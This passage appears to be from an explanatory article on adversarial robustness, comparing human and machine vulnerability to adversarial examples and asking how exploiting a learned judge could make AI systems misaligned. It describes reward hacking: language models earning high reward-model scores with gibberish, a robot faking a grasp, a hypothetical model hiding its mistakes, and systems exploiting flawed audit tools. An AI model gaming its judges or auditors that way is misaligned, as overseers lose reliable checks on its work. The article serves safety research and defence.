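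These results are reliable, but they do not show that people make the same mistakes as machines. When people choose which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat, neither choice is wrong, because both pictures show omelettes. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them directly what an altered picture showed. Pictures produced with networks that lack convolution also influenced people, so the influence does not depend on convolutional networks resembling the visual system.

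Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people can often guess which label a machine will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement dropped nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. Many of the images in these studies were obviously strange, so people could make educated guesses from colour and other superficial features.

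In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's attacks on robust classifiers affected people much more strongly. People sorted pictures into nine categories. Small changes built with ordinary networks hardly affected their answers, but changes of the same size built with robust networks greatly disrupted them. Giving people 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference. The largest changes had a Euclidean size of 30, while two typical ImageNet pictures differ by about 130. Random changes of size 30 had no effect.

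This is the best evidence that human vision has similar weak points, but it is hard to say that people were wrong. If most people see a different animal after the change, perhaps the picture now shows a different animal. The same problem affects tests of machines. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also often mislabel attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, so networks are closer to human performance than their scores suggest.

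Elsayed and colleagues give two reasons why people with more time might resist their attacks. Feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lack, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that can't be built using such networks. The Go results also leave it unclear whether people are more robust, because the researchers never trained an adversary against a person who forgot each defeat, like the person in Gleave's chess example.

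The closest thing to such an experiment is a 2020 study by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan. They used models of human decision-making to train artificial opponents, which then steered people's choices in three simple tasks. Outside the laboratory, as FAR.AI notes, cults have manipulated people into giving up their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives. People handle faint noise in pictures and rings of stones in Go better than the machines do, but this does not make them robust in general. If people with ordinary human values can be exploited, then exploitability alone is not a sign of the wrong values.

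### From exploitable to misaligned

A system can fail to reach its goal, or it can be misaligned and pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. KataGo's defeats are failures of the first kind, because it misjudged the position and nothing in its play suggests any aim other than winning. The text models that relied on single words are a little closer to misalignment, because they had learned a different rule from the intended one. But they only labelled texts and did not act to achieve a goal.

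Researchers at FAR.AI largely agree. They write that most adversarial examples so far look like incompetence, and that capable systems pursuing the wrong goals are more alarming than incompetent ones. Developers often train a main system using another learned system to judge its work. The researchers argue that if the main system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, it may end up misaligned.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which takes far less human labor than asking people about every answer. But this training is also a search for answers that the reward model scores too highly. The language model can therefore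 exploit the reward model's errors as the adversary exploited KataGo's, even though nobody intended an attack.

A small calculation shows why a judge that is nearly always right may not be good enough. Suppose that a reward model overrates one in every thousand of a language model's answers, and gives these bad answers higher scores than any good one. If developers generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that they keep a bad one is

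1 − 0.999ᴺ.

If a reward model has a 0.1% chance of misjudging each answer, independently of the others, the chance that a search finds at least one mistake is 0.1% for a single answer, about 10% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. The reward model is equally accurate throughout, but a longer search is more likely to find its mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this point about any function that judges actions well on natural inputs and then guides an enormous search for unnatural ones.

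There is evidence that judges have such weaknesses. According to FAR.AI, reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the language model for moving too far from the behaviour it originally learned by imitating text. Human judges can also be fooled. In one experiment, a robot learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

FAR.AI's researchers used their own judgment to rate how vulnerable several training and checking methods are to this problem. "Helper" means the system that judges, guides or checks the main one.

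| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned judge | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model that imitates people consults copies of itself and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
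| Tools for auditing a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because it does not reward the system for a high score from a judge, but it limits the system to roughly human performance. Auditing tools are safer when developers use them only once, at the end of training. If developers adjust the training and rerun the audit after each failure, the system gets repeated chances to pass by exploiting a flaw in the tool.

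An exploitable judge could plausibly lead to a misaligned system in this way, but a language model that produces highly rated gibberish behaves badly without necessarily having a new aim. It would be misaligned in the more worrying sense if it had learned to pursue high scores in general and did so in new situations, for example by hiding its mistakes. The attacks on spam filters, speech recognizers, robots and Go programs were not designed to test whether this happens.

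Some errors by a judge may also be harmless, as long as it never rates a disaster highly. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination and takes away 10 for a crash, but mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time but could not make the car crash.

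Developers could also try to make alignment methods work with imperfect judges. They could keep the main system from querying tools it does not need for training, and use several very different checks so that one flaw cannot defeat them all. FAR.AI also suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier version and continuing its training with the latest judge. The judge then only has to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly.

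Carlini likewise advises alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* he also defends adversarial testing for people who do not expect an attacker. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance. But a successful attack shows only that a failure is possible, not that it will happen when nobody is searching for it.

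### The 2023 forecast and later evidence

In March 2023, researchers at FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They would consider it solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker might still be able to trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade.

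The researchers thought an early solution would take either an unexpected breakthrough or steady progress alongside AI capabilities. After transformative AI, much more of the economy would depend on vulnerable systems, so companies and governments would spend more on defence, and AI could do some of the research. Cryptography had followed a similar path, with codebreakers defeating most ciphers until mathematicians found ones that withstood decades of attack. But better AI would also help attackers, the main reason they thought the problem might never be solved. Their probabilities are subjective and predate most of the work on defending Go programs and larger language models.

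*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) is more hopeful, taking the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that better training might remove the remaining differences between classifiers and people. A commenter replied that adversarial training requires developers to specify what an attacker may change and to know the correct answer for each altered input. For human values, developers would have to ask people, who are slow to answer and may also be fooled by adversarial examples. Carlini pointed out that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had improved steadily until about 2020 but improved little over the next four years.

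Work from 2026 supports both sides. The results for the touchdown robots and for *TransferBreaker*'s defence of private speech recognizers are encouraging. On the other side, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested directly whether robust image classifiers categorize images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

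Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people's individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement had to average 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and each person's choice had to match exactly one of them. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

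Reznik and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure robustness separately from agreement with people. The distinction also matters for learned judges, because a judge could resist small changes to an answer and still disagree with people about whether the answer is good.
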